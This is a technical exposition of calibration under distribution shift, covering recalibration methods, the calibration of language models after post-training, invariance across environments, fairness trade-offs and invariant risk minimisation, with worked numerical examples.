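Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared maps of different flexibility in *Beyond Overconfidence*. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, isotonic regression and a spline method gave lower calibration errors than temperature scaling. On four medical imaging datasets, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable. One medical dataset had only 780 images, so small sample size may be part of the reason, but another had more than 100,000.

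### When the mix of patients changes

More held-out data reduces overfitting but does not help if the new cases come from a different population. Suppose a score of 0.3 covers equal numbers of younger patients, whose true rate of illness is 0.2, and older patients, whose rate is 0.4. The average is 0.3, so the score is calibrated and every good fitting method will leave it alone. If 80% of the patients with this score in a new population are older, the true rate becomes

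0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36.

No one could have predicted this from the original scores and outcomes, which would have been exactly the same if the new population had instead been 80% younger, with a true rate of 0.24. Whatever value a map fitted on the original population gives to 0.3, it is off by at least 0.06 in one of the two possible new populations.

Knowing the patients' ages would help here if the event rate within each age group stayed the same. Without an assumption like this, even complete records of the new population's inputs are not enough if the outcomes are missing. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two target populations that have identical inputs and scores but event rates of 1/4 and 3/4. Any procedure must return the same probability for both, so it is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them.

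Checking for a change in the overall event rate can miss the problem completely. In another of their examples, the scores 1/4 and 3/4 are equally common and match the true event rates in the source population. In the target population, the two rates are swapped. The overall rate is 1/2 in both populations, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 1/2.

### Recalibration measured under shift

Yaniv Ovadia and co-authors found in 2019 that calibration tends to get worse as test data move away from the training data. Recent measurements confirm that this also happens after recalibration, but the size of the damage varies a great deal. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), gives these ECE values for image classifiers trained with cross-entropy:

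| Test data | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, same image styles as in training | 18.6% | 3.1% |
| Office-Home, a new image style | 36.5% | 15.1% |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from a new hospital | 12.2% | 6.2% |
| iWildCam, new camera traps | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs | 25.8% | 36.2% |

In the Office-Home test, temperature scaling more than halved the calibration error on the new style, but the remaining error was almost five times as large as on familiar styles. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, temperature scaling made the predictions worse. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a similar problem for a digit classifier calibrated on postal digits and house numbers. The classifier's ECE was about 1.5% on those sources and 16.2% on a different set of handwritten digits.

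Hekler and colleagues offer a likely explanation for why recalibration sometimes makes calibration worse. The newer image models in their study were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the fitted map raised their confidence. For one of them, ConvNeXt, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But when the researchers corrupted the images with noise, blur or fog, accuracy fell more than confidence did. This offset the original underconfidence, so the unadjusted scores became better calibrated, but the map still raised them. For the model EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

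Some methods reduce this damage without any data from the target population. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) added photographs of textures to the held-out cases before fitting the map. The textures were unrelated to the eight tasks, which ranged from recognising animals to reading mammograms. With about one texture image for every ten ordinary cases, even temperature scaling became one of the best methods under shift across the tasks.

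This is probably because no confident answer is right for a texture, so fitting produces a map that lowers confidence. That would also explain the main drawback, that calibration on familiar data often got worse. The method also did not work for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Using the texture images often made their calibration under shift worse.

Another option is to fit one map on several sources. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*. On Office-Home, their method's ECE was 8.86 percentage points lower than that of methods designed to use unlabelled target data. Afrin and Shihab more recently compared recalibration maps for language-model judges on eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. The average ECE was 0.393 without recalibration and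 0.281 with a temperature fitted on one other task. Fitting the temperature on all the tasks except the target lowered it only slightly more, to 0.271. The more flexible maps did worse when fitted on a single task, with an ECE of 0.349 for isotonic regression and 0.371 for Platt scaling.

A temperature fitted on 16 labelled cases from the target task gave the lowest error, 0.254. It increased the squared loss in only 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on another task. With the same 16 labels, a statistical test that Afrin and Shihab derived for rejecting bad maps detected none of the bad maps. In simulations, it detected only 13% even with 1,024 labels.

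These ECE values are useful for comparing methods, but they overstate the calibration error. Each test set had only 24 cases in four bins, and at six cases per bin, a perfectly calibrated predictor of a 50% event would have an ECE of about 0.16 by chance.

### Language models before and after post-training

A base model is a language model trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a step called post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The study compared the probability a model gave to each of the four options with how often that option was correct.

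The ECE rose in all six pairs of models. It went from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.040 to 0.137 for Qwen3 30B and from 0.103 to 0.245 for Gemma 3 27B. Accuracy improved in every pair, but the squared loss of the probabilities got worse. Most of the increase came from post-training, which added about 0.13 on average, and formatting the question as a chat added nearly 0.03 more. The models' confidence in an answer was also higher when the chat presented it as their own than when it came from the user.

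Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) connect this pattern to the loss used in training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, they sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which learn by minimising cross-entropy, were well calibrated when they answered directly. When they compared three versions of one model, the base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version further trained on people's preferences, using a loss that, unlike cross-entropy, is not proper.

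A proper loss is only part of the explanation, though. Base models lost their calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering. The correct answer was nearly always the most common one, but its share of the samples was much smaller than its accuracy warranted. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can correct its confidence during training only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to reach. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning, regardless of the instruction dataset. It treats this partly as distribution shift, since training on one set of examples doesn't guarantee calibration on another.

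The effect of post-training also depends on the task and the measure of confidence. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of models on recognising what a user's request is about. Calibration got worse after post-training in five pairs and better in three. ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, however, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had found that Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.167.

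One proposed repair takes the confidence from the base model and the answer from its post-trained version. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that this worked poorly for five Qwen3 models that reason at length. Measuring how often a model's repeated answers agreed was more reliable.

Companies often give outsiders no access to their base models or token probabilities, so researchers ask the finished models to state their confidence. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConfidenceBench*, testing 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Those two models had the lowest average squared loss, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Five models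 did worse than that, and the worst scored 0.367. A model can also lower its squared loss by knowing more answers, so the ranking doesn't measure calibration alone.

In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that language models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. This is the same problem as with the younger and older patients. A stated confidence of 80% can be too high for a hard question and too low for an easy one, but a map whose only input is the stated confidence has to move both in the same direction.

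## Why calibration in every environment amounts to invariance

A single map could correct a language model's stated confidence on both hard and easy questions if answers given with the same confidence were right equally often on both. For example, if answers given with 80% confidence were right 70% of the time on both, the map would replace 0.8 with 0.7. Hard and easy questions would then be two environments across which the stated confidence is invariant. Wald and colleagues proved that a single map can calibrate an invariant predictor in every environment.

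### The lemma and its proof

Write r_e(v) for the average outcome among the cases from environment e that receive the score v. A predictor f is calibrated in every environment if

r_e(v) = v

for every environment e and every score v that f returns there. It is invariant if

r_e(v) = r_e′(v)

for any two environments e and e′ and every score v that occurs in both. The lemma connects the two conditions:

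- If f is calibrated in every environment, then f is invariant.
- If f is invariant, then a single map g makes g(f(x)) calibrated in every environment, and the squared error of g(f(x)) is no higher than that of f in any of them.

Calibration implies invariance because r_e(v) and r_e′(v) both equal v, and so equal each other.

For the converse, let g(v) be the outcome rate that the environments share at the score v. Then g(f(x)) is calibrated in each environment e. The cases that receive a value q may have had different original scores, but the outcome rate in e was q at each of those scores, so it is q over all of them together. As in the proof for a single population, replacing each score with the average outcome at that score lowers the squared error in e by the average of (f(X) − g(f(X)))² over that environment's cases, and it can't raise any other proper loss.

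Suppose two hospitals use the earlier predictor, which returned 0.2 and 0.8 when the true rates were 0.3 and 0.6, and those true rates hold in both hospitals. Half of the patients score 0.2 in the first hospital, and 90% do in the second. Replacing 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.8 with 0.6 calibrates the predictor in both hospitals and reduces the squared error by 0.025 in the first and 0.013 in the second. Invariance holds even though the overall illness rates differ, at 45% and 33%.

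If a predictor is invariant, the shared rate g(v) is also the rate in the pooled data, however many patients each hospital contributes. Hospitals that knew their predictor was invariant could therefore fit an ordinary recalibration map to the pooled cases and ignore where each case came from. They would need the hospital labels only to check whether the predictor was invariant.

### What the equivalence leaves open

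A predictor is calibrated exactly when no map applied to its scores lowers its expected loss, so it is calibrated in every environment exactly when leaving the scores unchanged is best in each one. Invariance is slightly weaker and holds exactly when the same map is best in every environment.

The word "best" matters because a shared map can calibrate a predictor by merging its scores, and such a map is no evidence of invariance. For example, if two hospitals both have an illness rate of 30%, mapping every score to 0.3 calibrates any predictor in both, even one whose scores mean quite different things in the two hospitals.

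Merging can also destroy invariance. The earlier bin contained scores of 0.62 and 0.68, whose true rates were 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose these rates hold in two hospitals, but 80% of the cases in the bin have the lower score at one hospital and only 20% do at the other. The bin's rate is then 0.54 at the first hospital and 0.66 at the second. Histogram binning has turned an invariant predictor into one that can't be calibrated in both hospitals, whatever value the bin is given. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it never gives two different scores the same value.

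The definition also does not constrain scores that occur in only one environment. In the earlier example, patients with a score of 0.9 are ill at a rate of 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in the other. Suppose a model uses a mark on the X-ray to identify the hospital, and gives these patients 0.901 in the first and 0.899 in the second. No score now occurs in both hospitals, so the predictor counts as invariant, and the map in the lemma sends 0.901 to 0.85 and 0.899 to 0.95. The result is calibrated in each hospital but relies entirely on the mark. Anyone who tests for invariance should therefore check how much the environments' scores overlap before trusting a good result.

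For yes/no outcomes, the average determines the whole distribution, so invariance means that the outcome is independent of the environment once the score is known. For other outcomes, invariance means only that the average outcome for a given score is the same in every environment. A model might predict a five-day stay for patients in two hospitals where the average stay is five days. In one hospital, every patient stays five days, while in the other, half leave after one day and half after nine. The prediction is invariant, but it would be a poor basis for planning beds in the second hospital.

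Wald and colleagues deal with this in their regression results by requiring the predictor to output both a correct mean and a correct variance. That can be too strict. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Y equals an input X1 plus noise, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best prediction of Y from X1 is X1 itself in both environments, so the mean of Y given X1 is invariant, but no function of X1 can give the correct variance in both.

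### An example with two inputs

The lemma is easiest to see in a problem small enough to list every case. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses one with two inputs, X1 and X2, each of which is +1 or −1. The outcome Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. X1 disagrees with Y in 25% of cases in every environment. X2 disagrees with Y in 10% of cases in one training environment and 20% in the other, but in 90% of cases in the test environment. X2 is therefore a better guide to Y than X1 in training, but a much worse one in the test environment.

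The example is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. X1 corresponds to whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), and X2 to whether the image is red or green.

With equal numbers of cases from the two training environments, X2 disagrees with Y in 15% of the pooled data. When both inputs are +1, the probability that Y is +1 is then

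(0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) = 0.944.

The same calculation gives the other scores of the best pooled predictor, and repeating it within each environment gives the true rates:

| X1 | X2 | Pooled score | Rate, X2 wrong 10% | Rate, X2 wrong 20% | Rate at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.923 | 0.250 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.654 | 0.750 | 0.571 | 0.036 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.346 | 0.250 | 0.429 | 0.964 |
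| −1 | −1 | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.750 |

The pooled predictor gives a probability above one half exactly when X2 is +1. It is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. A predictor that used only X1 would be right 75% of the time in each of the three environments.

The pooled predictor is perfectly calibrated on the pooled training data, so neither its loss nor its pooled calibration reveals a problem. The difference between the two training columns is a sign of the problem, but a fairly faint one, since the expected calibration error is only 0.043 within each training environment, compared with 0.641 at test.

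### The map that recovers the invariant predictor

A recalibration map can make this predictor calibrated in all three environments using only its scores. The map sends 0.944, 0.654, 0.346 and 0.056 to 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25, respectively. The adjusted score is then 0.75 whenever X1 is +1 and 0.25 whenever X1 is −1.

The map raises the squared error on the pooled training data from 0.109 to 0.1875 but lowers the error on the test data from 0.492 to 0.1875. No method that chooses a map by its pooled training loss would pick this one. The lemma guarantees that the error won't rise only if the original predictor is invariant, and this one was not.

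The repair is possible only because the four pairs of inputs have four different scores, so the score determines both inputs. If the model had used X2 alone and returned 0.85 or 0.15, no map of the score could have recovered X1.

The map also has to go up, down and up again as the score rises, which no standard method except histogram binning could do. A monotone map, one that never changes direction, can merge only neighbouring scores. To calibrate the predictor in both training environments, it would have to divide the four scores into blocks of neighbours, each with the same outcome rate in both environments. No single score or block of three meets this condition. The two lowest scores together have a rate of 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, and the two highest have 0.9 and 0.8. The two middle scores together have a rate of 0.5 in both, but merging them leaves 0.944 and 0.056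 on their own, where the rates differ. A monotone map must therefore merge all four scores and send everything to 0.5.

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling therefore can't find the useful answer with any amount of data, because fitting either one to the pooled cases would leave this predictor unchanged.

Even if the map need not be monotone, only two predictors are calibrated in both training environments. Kamath and colleagues list the outcome rate for all 15 non-empty sets of input pairs and find only five sets whose rate does not depend on how often X2 is wrong. These five sets can form complete groupings in three ways: all pairs together, a split by X1, and a split by whether X1 and X2 agree. Both halves of the last split have a rate of 0.5, so it gives the same prediction as putting all pairs together. The two calibrated predictors are therefore the constant 0.5 and the one that uses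 X1, which has the lower squared error.

This depends on the two training environments being different. If X2 had been wrong in 10% of cases in both, the best pooled predictor would have been calibrated in each and invariant across them, and it would have failed just as badly at test. Wald and colleagues define a spurious correlation as a dependence of the outcome on the environment that remains once the score is known. By that definition, the predictor would have had no spurious correlation that anyone could detect from the training environments.

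### One map for everyone or one for each group

Here, the environment-specific adjustment described earlier uses a separate map for each known environment. With enough data, it calibrates any predictor in those environments, whether or not the predictor is invariant.

In the example with two inputs, separate maps replace the pooled scores with the rates in the two training columns. The squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.080 in the environment where X2 is wrong 10% of the time, and from 0.135 to 0.132 in the other. Both errors are far below the 0.1875 of the shared map that recovers X1. The separate maps are the better choice for someone who will only see cases from these two environments and knows which one each case comes from.

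The test environment has no map of its own, and using either of these maps there would give the wrong answer 90% of the time, because both follow X2.

After a separate map adjusts each group's scores, equal adjusted scores have equal outcome rates in every group. The lemma's conclusion therefore holds for the adjusted scores, but only because the adjustment used the group label as an input. Calibration across environments is informative because one predictor must achieve it from the inputs alone. A model that passes this test either produces scores that mean the same thing in each environment or, as with the mark on the X-ray, uses its inputs to distinguish the environments.

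### Calibration within groups and equal error rates

If the environments are demographic groups, invariance is a fairness condition. Fairness researchers call it sufficiency, because once the score is known, a person's group gives no further information about the outcome. In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest using groups as environments so that the best way to treat people with similar relevant features is the same in every group.

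Sufficiency conflicts with another common idea of fairness, that a predictor should make errors equally often in every group. Suppose a score takes the values 0.8 and 0.2 and is calibrated in two groups of 600 people. A decision-maker flags everyone with a score of 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 300 | 100 |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 300 | 500 |
| People for whom the event happens | 300 (50%) | 180 (30%) |
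| Flagged among those without the event | 60 of 300 (20%) | 20 of 420 (5%) |
| Missed among those with the event | 60 of 300 (20%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of the event in both groups, and the decision-maker applies the same rule to everyone. Even so, among people who will not have the event, those in group A are about four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Among people who will have it, those in group B are nearly three times as likely to be missed as those in group A.

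Jon Kleinberg and co-authors proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that this is not a quirk of the numbers. Let μ be the share of a group for whom the event happens, x the average score of those for whom it does not, and y the average score of those for whom it does. If the score is calibrated in the group, the average score of the whole group equals μ, so

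(1 − μ)x + μy = μ.

In group A, the average score is x = 0.32 for people without the event and y = 0.68 for people with it. In group B, the averages are 0.23 and 0.47. Calibration within a group puts x and y on a line determined by the group's event rate μ. The lines for two different rates cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where everyone without the event has a score of 0 and everyone with it has a score of 1. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal event rates, a score that is calibrated in each group must therefore give different average scores across groups to people with the same outcome.

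Alexandra Chouldechova derived a related result for yes/no decisions at about the same time. If p is the share of flagged people for whom the event happens, then

share flagged without the event = μ/(1 − μ) × (1 − p)/p × share flagged with the event.

Here p is 0.8 in both groups. For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it gives 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.05. If p is the same in both groups but μ differs, the two error rates can't both be equal across the groups unless the decisions are perfect or nobody is flagged.

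The decision-maker could bring the rates of missed cases closer together by also flagging some people in group B with a score of 0.2. But people in group A with the same 20% risk would not be flagged, so equal scores would no longer lead to equal treatment. Which kind of equality matters more depends on what being flagged does to people and on what caused the difference in event rates, so the mathematics alone does not settle it.

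If the event rates are equal, both conditions can hold together. In the example with two inputs, half of the outcomes in every environment are +1, and the predictor based on X1 is always wrong for 25% of positive cases and 25% of negative cases. Similarly, Arjovsky and colleagues note that on Colored MNIST, methods that match the distribution of scores among cases with the same outcome could in principle work as well as methods that match the outcome rate at each score. They expect the first kind to fail if, for example, the mix of digits changes between environments.

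### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues arrived at the same condition without starting from calibration. They wanted to train models to ignore correlations that vary between data sources. Their example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs are on green pasture and 90% in another, the variation suggests that the classifier should ignore the background.

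Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a function w, which turns those features into a prediction. IRM looks for the pair with the lowest total loss over the training environments, provided that no other function of Φ has a lower loss than w in any of them.

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the average outcome at each value of Φ determines the best function w of Φ in an environment. One function can be best in every environment only if these averages agree wherever the values of Φ overlap. If Φ is the predictor's score, w is a recalibration map, and IRM's central condition is that a single recalibration map be best in every environment. As Wald and colleagues point out, this is exactly invariance as defined above. In the example with two inputs, IRM chooses the predictor based on X1.

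Solving this problem directly is hard, because checking the condition for each candidate representation means solving another optimisation problem in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version called IRMv1. It treats Φ as the whole predictor and asks only whether multiplying its output by some number w would lower the loss. If R_e is the expected loss in environment e, IRMv1 minimises the sum over the training environments of

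R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)².

The second term is zero when the loss is flat at w = 1, which for these losses means that no rescaling of the output can lower the loss. The constant λ sets the weight of this term.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests IRMv1 on Colored MNIST. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 87.4% of images correctly in the training environments and 17.1% at test. A network trained with IRMv1 classified 70.8% and 66.9% correctly, not far below the 73.5% and 73.0% of a network that never saw the colours. The paper also plots the outcome rate against each network's logit separately for each environment, which shows invariance directly. The curves lay closer together for the IRMv1 network, except at extreme logits, where there were few cases.

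The comparison was not quite fair, however. According to Kamath and colleagues, the settings for IRMv1 were chosen using results that included the test environment, while the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. When they used random settings for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss. But when they picked the IRMv1 network by its results on the training environments, as one would have to in practice, it did worse on the test environment than always predicting 0.5.

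### How the practical penalty misses the target

Instead of searching over all maps, IRMv1 considers only multiplication by a scalar w. For cross-entropy, where Φ is a logit, this is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/w. The penalty is therefore zero whenever temperature scaling would leave the predictor unchanged in every environment. This is true of every predictor that is calibrated in each environment, but it can also be true of predictors that are not.

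With squared loss, a zero IRMv1 penalty does not guarantee calibration. Let outcomes be −1 and +1 and put predictions on the same scale, so that a probability p becomes 2p − 1. The penalty is zero if the average of (Φ(X) − Y)Φ(X) is zero in each environment. Calibration requires the residual Φ(X) − Y to be uncorrelated with every function of the prediction, but IRMv1 checks only the prediction itself.

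Arjovsky and colleagues knew that a predictor that always returns zero has no penalty, even if the average outcome is not zero. They expected the ordinary loss term to rule out such cases, but left open whether the two terms together rule out every non-invariant predictor.

Kamath and colleagues found one by changing the percentages in the example with two inputs. X1 now disagrees with the outcome in 10% of cases everywhere, and X2 disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and again in 90% at test. X1 is now the better guide even during training. Converted to probabilities, the predictors and their expected squared errors are:

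| Predictor | Score if X1 and X2 are +1 | Score if X1 is +1 and X2 is −1 | Error, X2 wrong 20% | Error, X2 wrong 25% | Error at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest pooled loss | 0.969 | 0.723 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.152 |
| Exact IRM, using X1 only | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.978 | 0.647 | 0.075 | 0.084 | 0.191 |

(The scores for X1 = −1 mirror these.) The IRMv1 predictor relies on X2, which it was meant to ignore, even more than the predictor from ordinary training does, and its test error is more than twice that of exact IRM. All three predictors give the same yes/no answers because they all follow X1, so they differ only in their probabilities, and accuracy would not reveal the difference.

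The penalty fails to rule out this predictor because its errors cancel. In the environment where X2 is wrong 20% of the time, the two inputs agree in 74% of cases. In those cases the prediction is 0.956 in size, on the scale from −1 to +1, but should be 0.946. In the other 26% it is 0.294 but should be 0.385. Multiplying each error by the size of the prediction and the share of cases gives +0.0069 and −0.0069, which sum to zero. The two errors would not cancel in a check of calibration within the environment. The expected calibration error is 0.015 in this environment and 0.040 in the other. The training penalty of Wald and colleagues, described later, uses such a check, and in these problems it rules out every predictor except the invariant one and the constant.

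Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. The average that IRMv1 checks is a linear function of how often X2 is wrong, so if it is zero in two different environments, it is zero in all of them. As long as X2 is wrong in fewer than 28% of cases in each training environment, the predictor in the last row of the table has a lower loss than the invariant one, so IRMv1 selects it. Extra solutions of this type exist whenever X1 disagrees with the outcome in fewer than about 14.6% of cases (or more than 85.4%). The original benchmark happened to use 25%, so the flaw doesn't appear there.

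The effect was milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the new percentages, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ordinary training and did about as well at test, although in theory it should have done worse. The failure was clearer in a network that processed the digit and the colour separately, a setup closer to the idealised problem.

Requiring exact invariance is also a problem under any method, because in a finite sample the outcome rates at a given score will almost never match exactly across environments, even for a truly invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by slightly changing the percentages in three environments, for example from 25% and 10% to 24.5% and 10.5%. After these changes, requiring a zero IRMv1 penalty left only the constant prediction, while a moderate penalty gave almost the same predictor as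 before.

Any practical test therefore has to tolerate some difference, and the size of the difference it can detect depends on the number of cases at each score. In the first example with two inputs, the rates at a score of 0.654 were 0.75 and 0.57 in the training environments. With 100 cases from each environment at that score, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. At a score of 0.944, the rates were 0.964 and 0.923, and the same number of cases gives a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors.

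## Whether calibration on known environments carries over to new ones

If a hospital adopts a model after training, the tests for calibration and invariance included none of its cases. Whether the test results apply to its patients depends on how it differs from the hospitals that supplied the cases.

### Combinations of the known environments

Calibration in several environments carries over to any new environment whose distribution is a linear combination of theirs, as Wald and colleagues remark. For example, in a simple mixture, suppose a predictor is calibrated at two hospitals, and a regional centre receives 70% of its patients at random from one and 30% from the other. Among the centre's patients with a score of v, the outcome rate is v for those from each hospital, so it is v overall.

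The claim also covers combinations in which some weights are negative. For each environment e and score v, define the total residual

m_e(v) = E_e[(Y − v) · 1{f(X) = v}],

where the last factor is 1 for cases with a score of v and 0 for all others. Calibration in e means that m_e(v) is zero for every v. If a new distribution equals the sum of w_e P_e over the known environments, its total residual is the sum of w_e m_e(v). That sum is zero whatever the signs of the weights.

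Negative weights allow extrapolation, as in the earlier example with two inputs. X2 was wrong in 10% of cases in the first training environment, 20% in the second and 90% at test. The joint distribution of inputs and outcome changes linearly with this percentage, and 90 = 8 × 20 − 7 × 10, so the test distribution is eight times the second training distribution minus seven times the first. Any predictor calibrated in both training environments is therefore also calibrated at test, which is why two environments were enough in that example.

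Extrapolation can amplify small calibration errors. In a true mixture, the expected calibration error (ECE) can't exceed the largest ECE among the environments, but with weights of 8 and −7 it can be up to 15 times as large. The pooled predictor reached this limit because its residuals in the two training environments were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weighted residuals added up instead of cancelling. Its ECE rose from 0.043 in training to 0.641 at test.

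Most new hospitals are not combinations of old ones. In an earlier example, younger patients with an illness rate of 0.2 and older patients with a rate of 0.4 all received a score of 0.3. If every known hospital has equal numbers of both groups at that score, the score is calibrated in each hospital, however many there are. But no combination of these hospitals matches a new one where 80% of the patients with that score are older, which makes the true rate 0.36.

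### A model with stable and spurious features

Going beyond combinations requires an assumption about how environments can differ. Wald and colleagues make such an assumption for data with normally distributed features. In their first model, a patient is ill with the same probability η in every hospital, and the illness affects two groups of features. The stable features, such as signs of infection on an X-ray, have the same distribution among ill patients in every hospital, and likewise among healthy patients. The spurious features, such as technicians' marks, are also normally distributed within each of these two classes, but their averages and covariances differ between hospitals.

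The classifier adds up the features with fixed weights and passes the sum through an invertible function such as the sigmoid. If there are d spurious features and more than 2d training hospitals, and the hospitals differ in a sufficiently general way, then a classifier calibrated in all of them must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is then calibrated in every other hospital that fits the model, even one where the marks have the opposite meaning.

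### The case of one spurious feature

With one stable feature x and one spurious feature z, the proof takes only a few lines. Write the sum as t = ux + wz + b. For the stable feature, let a be the difference between the averages of ill and healthy patients, and s² the variance within each class. For the spurious feature in hospital e, call these μ_e and σ_e². The sum t is then normal within each class, with a separation M_e between the class averages and a variance V_e:

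M_e = ua + wμ_e,  V_e = u²s² + w²σ_e².

By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the true odds of illness at t is a straight line in t with slope M_e/V_e. The classifier turns t into the same prediction in every hospital, so calibration requires this slope to have the same value c everywhere. (With the sigmoid, c is 1, because t is then the logit of the prediction.) Setting M_e = cV_e and dividing by w, which is allowed if w is not zero, gives

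μ_e = cw · σ_e² + (cu²s² − ua)/w.

Only μ_e and σ_e² depend on the hospital, so if the classifier uses the spurious feature, the points (σ_e², μ_e) for all hospitals must lie on one line with slope cw.

Any two points lie on a line, so two hospitals are in general not enough to exclude the spurious feature. Three hospitals whose points do not lie on one line force the feature's weight w to be zero. Two hospitals are enough in special cases. For example, if the marks have the same variance in both hospitals but a different separation, the line through the two points is vertical, which no finite weight can produce.

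Three hospitals that do lie on a line can hide the problem completely. Suppose half of all patients are ill, the stable feature has a = 1 and s² = 1, and the classifier is the sigmoid of 2x + z:

| Hospital | μ_e | σ_e² | M_e = 2 + μ_e | V_e = 4 + σ_e² | True rate at a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 90% |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 90% |
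| New | −3 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 39% |

The marks are spurious here. Taken alone, a one-unit increase in z multiplies the odds of illness by about 20 in the first hospital but about 5 in the third. The classifier masks this difference by giving the stable feature twice the weight it should have on its own. It is perfectly calibrated in all three hospitals, but it fails in the new one, where a higher score means a lower risk.

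Such exact alignment has probability zero if the hospitals' averages and variances are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, but near-alignment is almost as bad. If μ_e in the third hospital were 4 instead of 5, the theorem would exclude this classifier, yet the true rate there at a score of 0.9 would be 87%. Detecting that 3-point difference at two standard errors would take about 450 patients with that score. The theorem assumes unlimited data and exact calibration, and it does not limit the spurious weight of a classifier that is only nearly calibrated.

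### More features and other causal directions

With d spurious features, μ_e becomes a vector and the variance becomes a covariance matrix Σ_e. The condition on the hospitals is that, for every non-zero vector x, the points Σ_e x + μ_e do not all lie in a flat of fewer than d dimensions. For k points in d dimensions to share such a flat, they must meet k − d conditions, and we can choose the d entries of x to try to meet them. Except for special values of μ_e and Σ_e, such an x is ruled out only when k − d is greater than d, so more than 2d hospitals are needed. With 20 spurious features, this takes 41 hospitals, and in practice nobody knows how many spurious features there are.

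The model also excludes any direct effect of the hospital on the outcome. This assumption matters even for a classifier that ignores the marks. Suppose the classifier was calibrated where half of all patients were ill, and a new hospital has an illness rate of 20%. The odds of illness at every score are a quarter of what they were, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true rate of 69%. If illness rates differed across the training hospitals in this model, no classifier that ignores the marks could be calibrated in all of them.

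The second theorem, which concerns regression, allows illness rates to differ between hospitals if the differences come from causes included among the model's features. The distribution of these causes, such as smoking, varies between hospitals, but their effect on the outcome does not. Other features are spurious consequences of the outcome. A linear predictor that gives a correct mean and variance in every training hospital must use the true effects of the causes and ignore the spurious features. With d_c causes and d spurious features, this result requires more than d_c + 2 hospitals and more than d, and the hospitals must meet a similar condition on how much they differ. For 5 causes and 20 spurious features, 21 sufficiently different hospitals would be enough.

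Both theorems assume there are no hidden variables, so neither applies if an unrecorded cause differs between hospitals. Wald and colleagues treat the theorems more as motivation for their practical methods than as justification.

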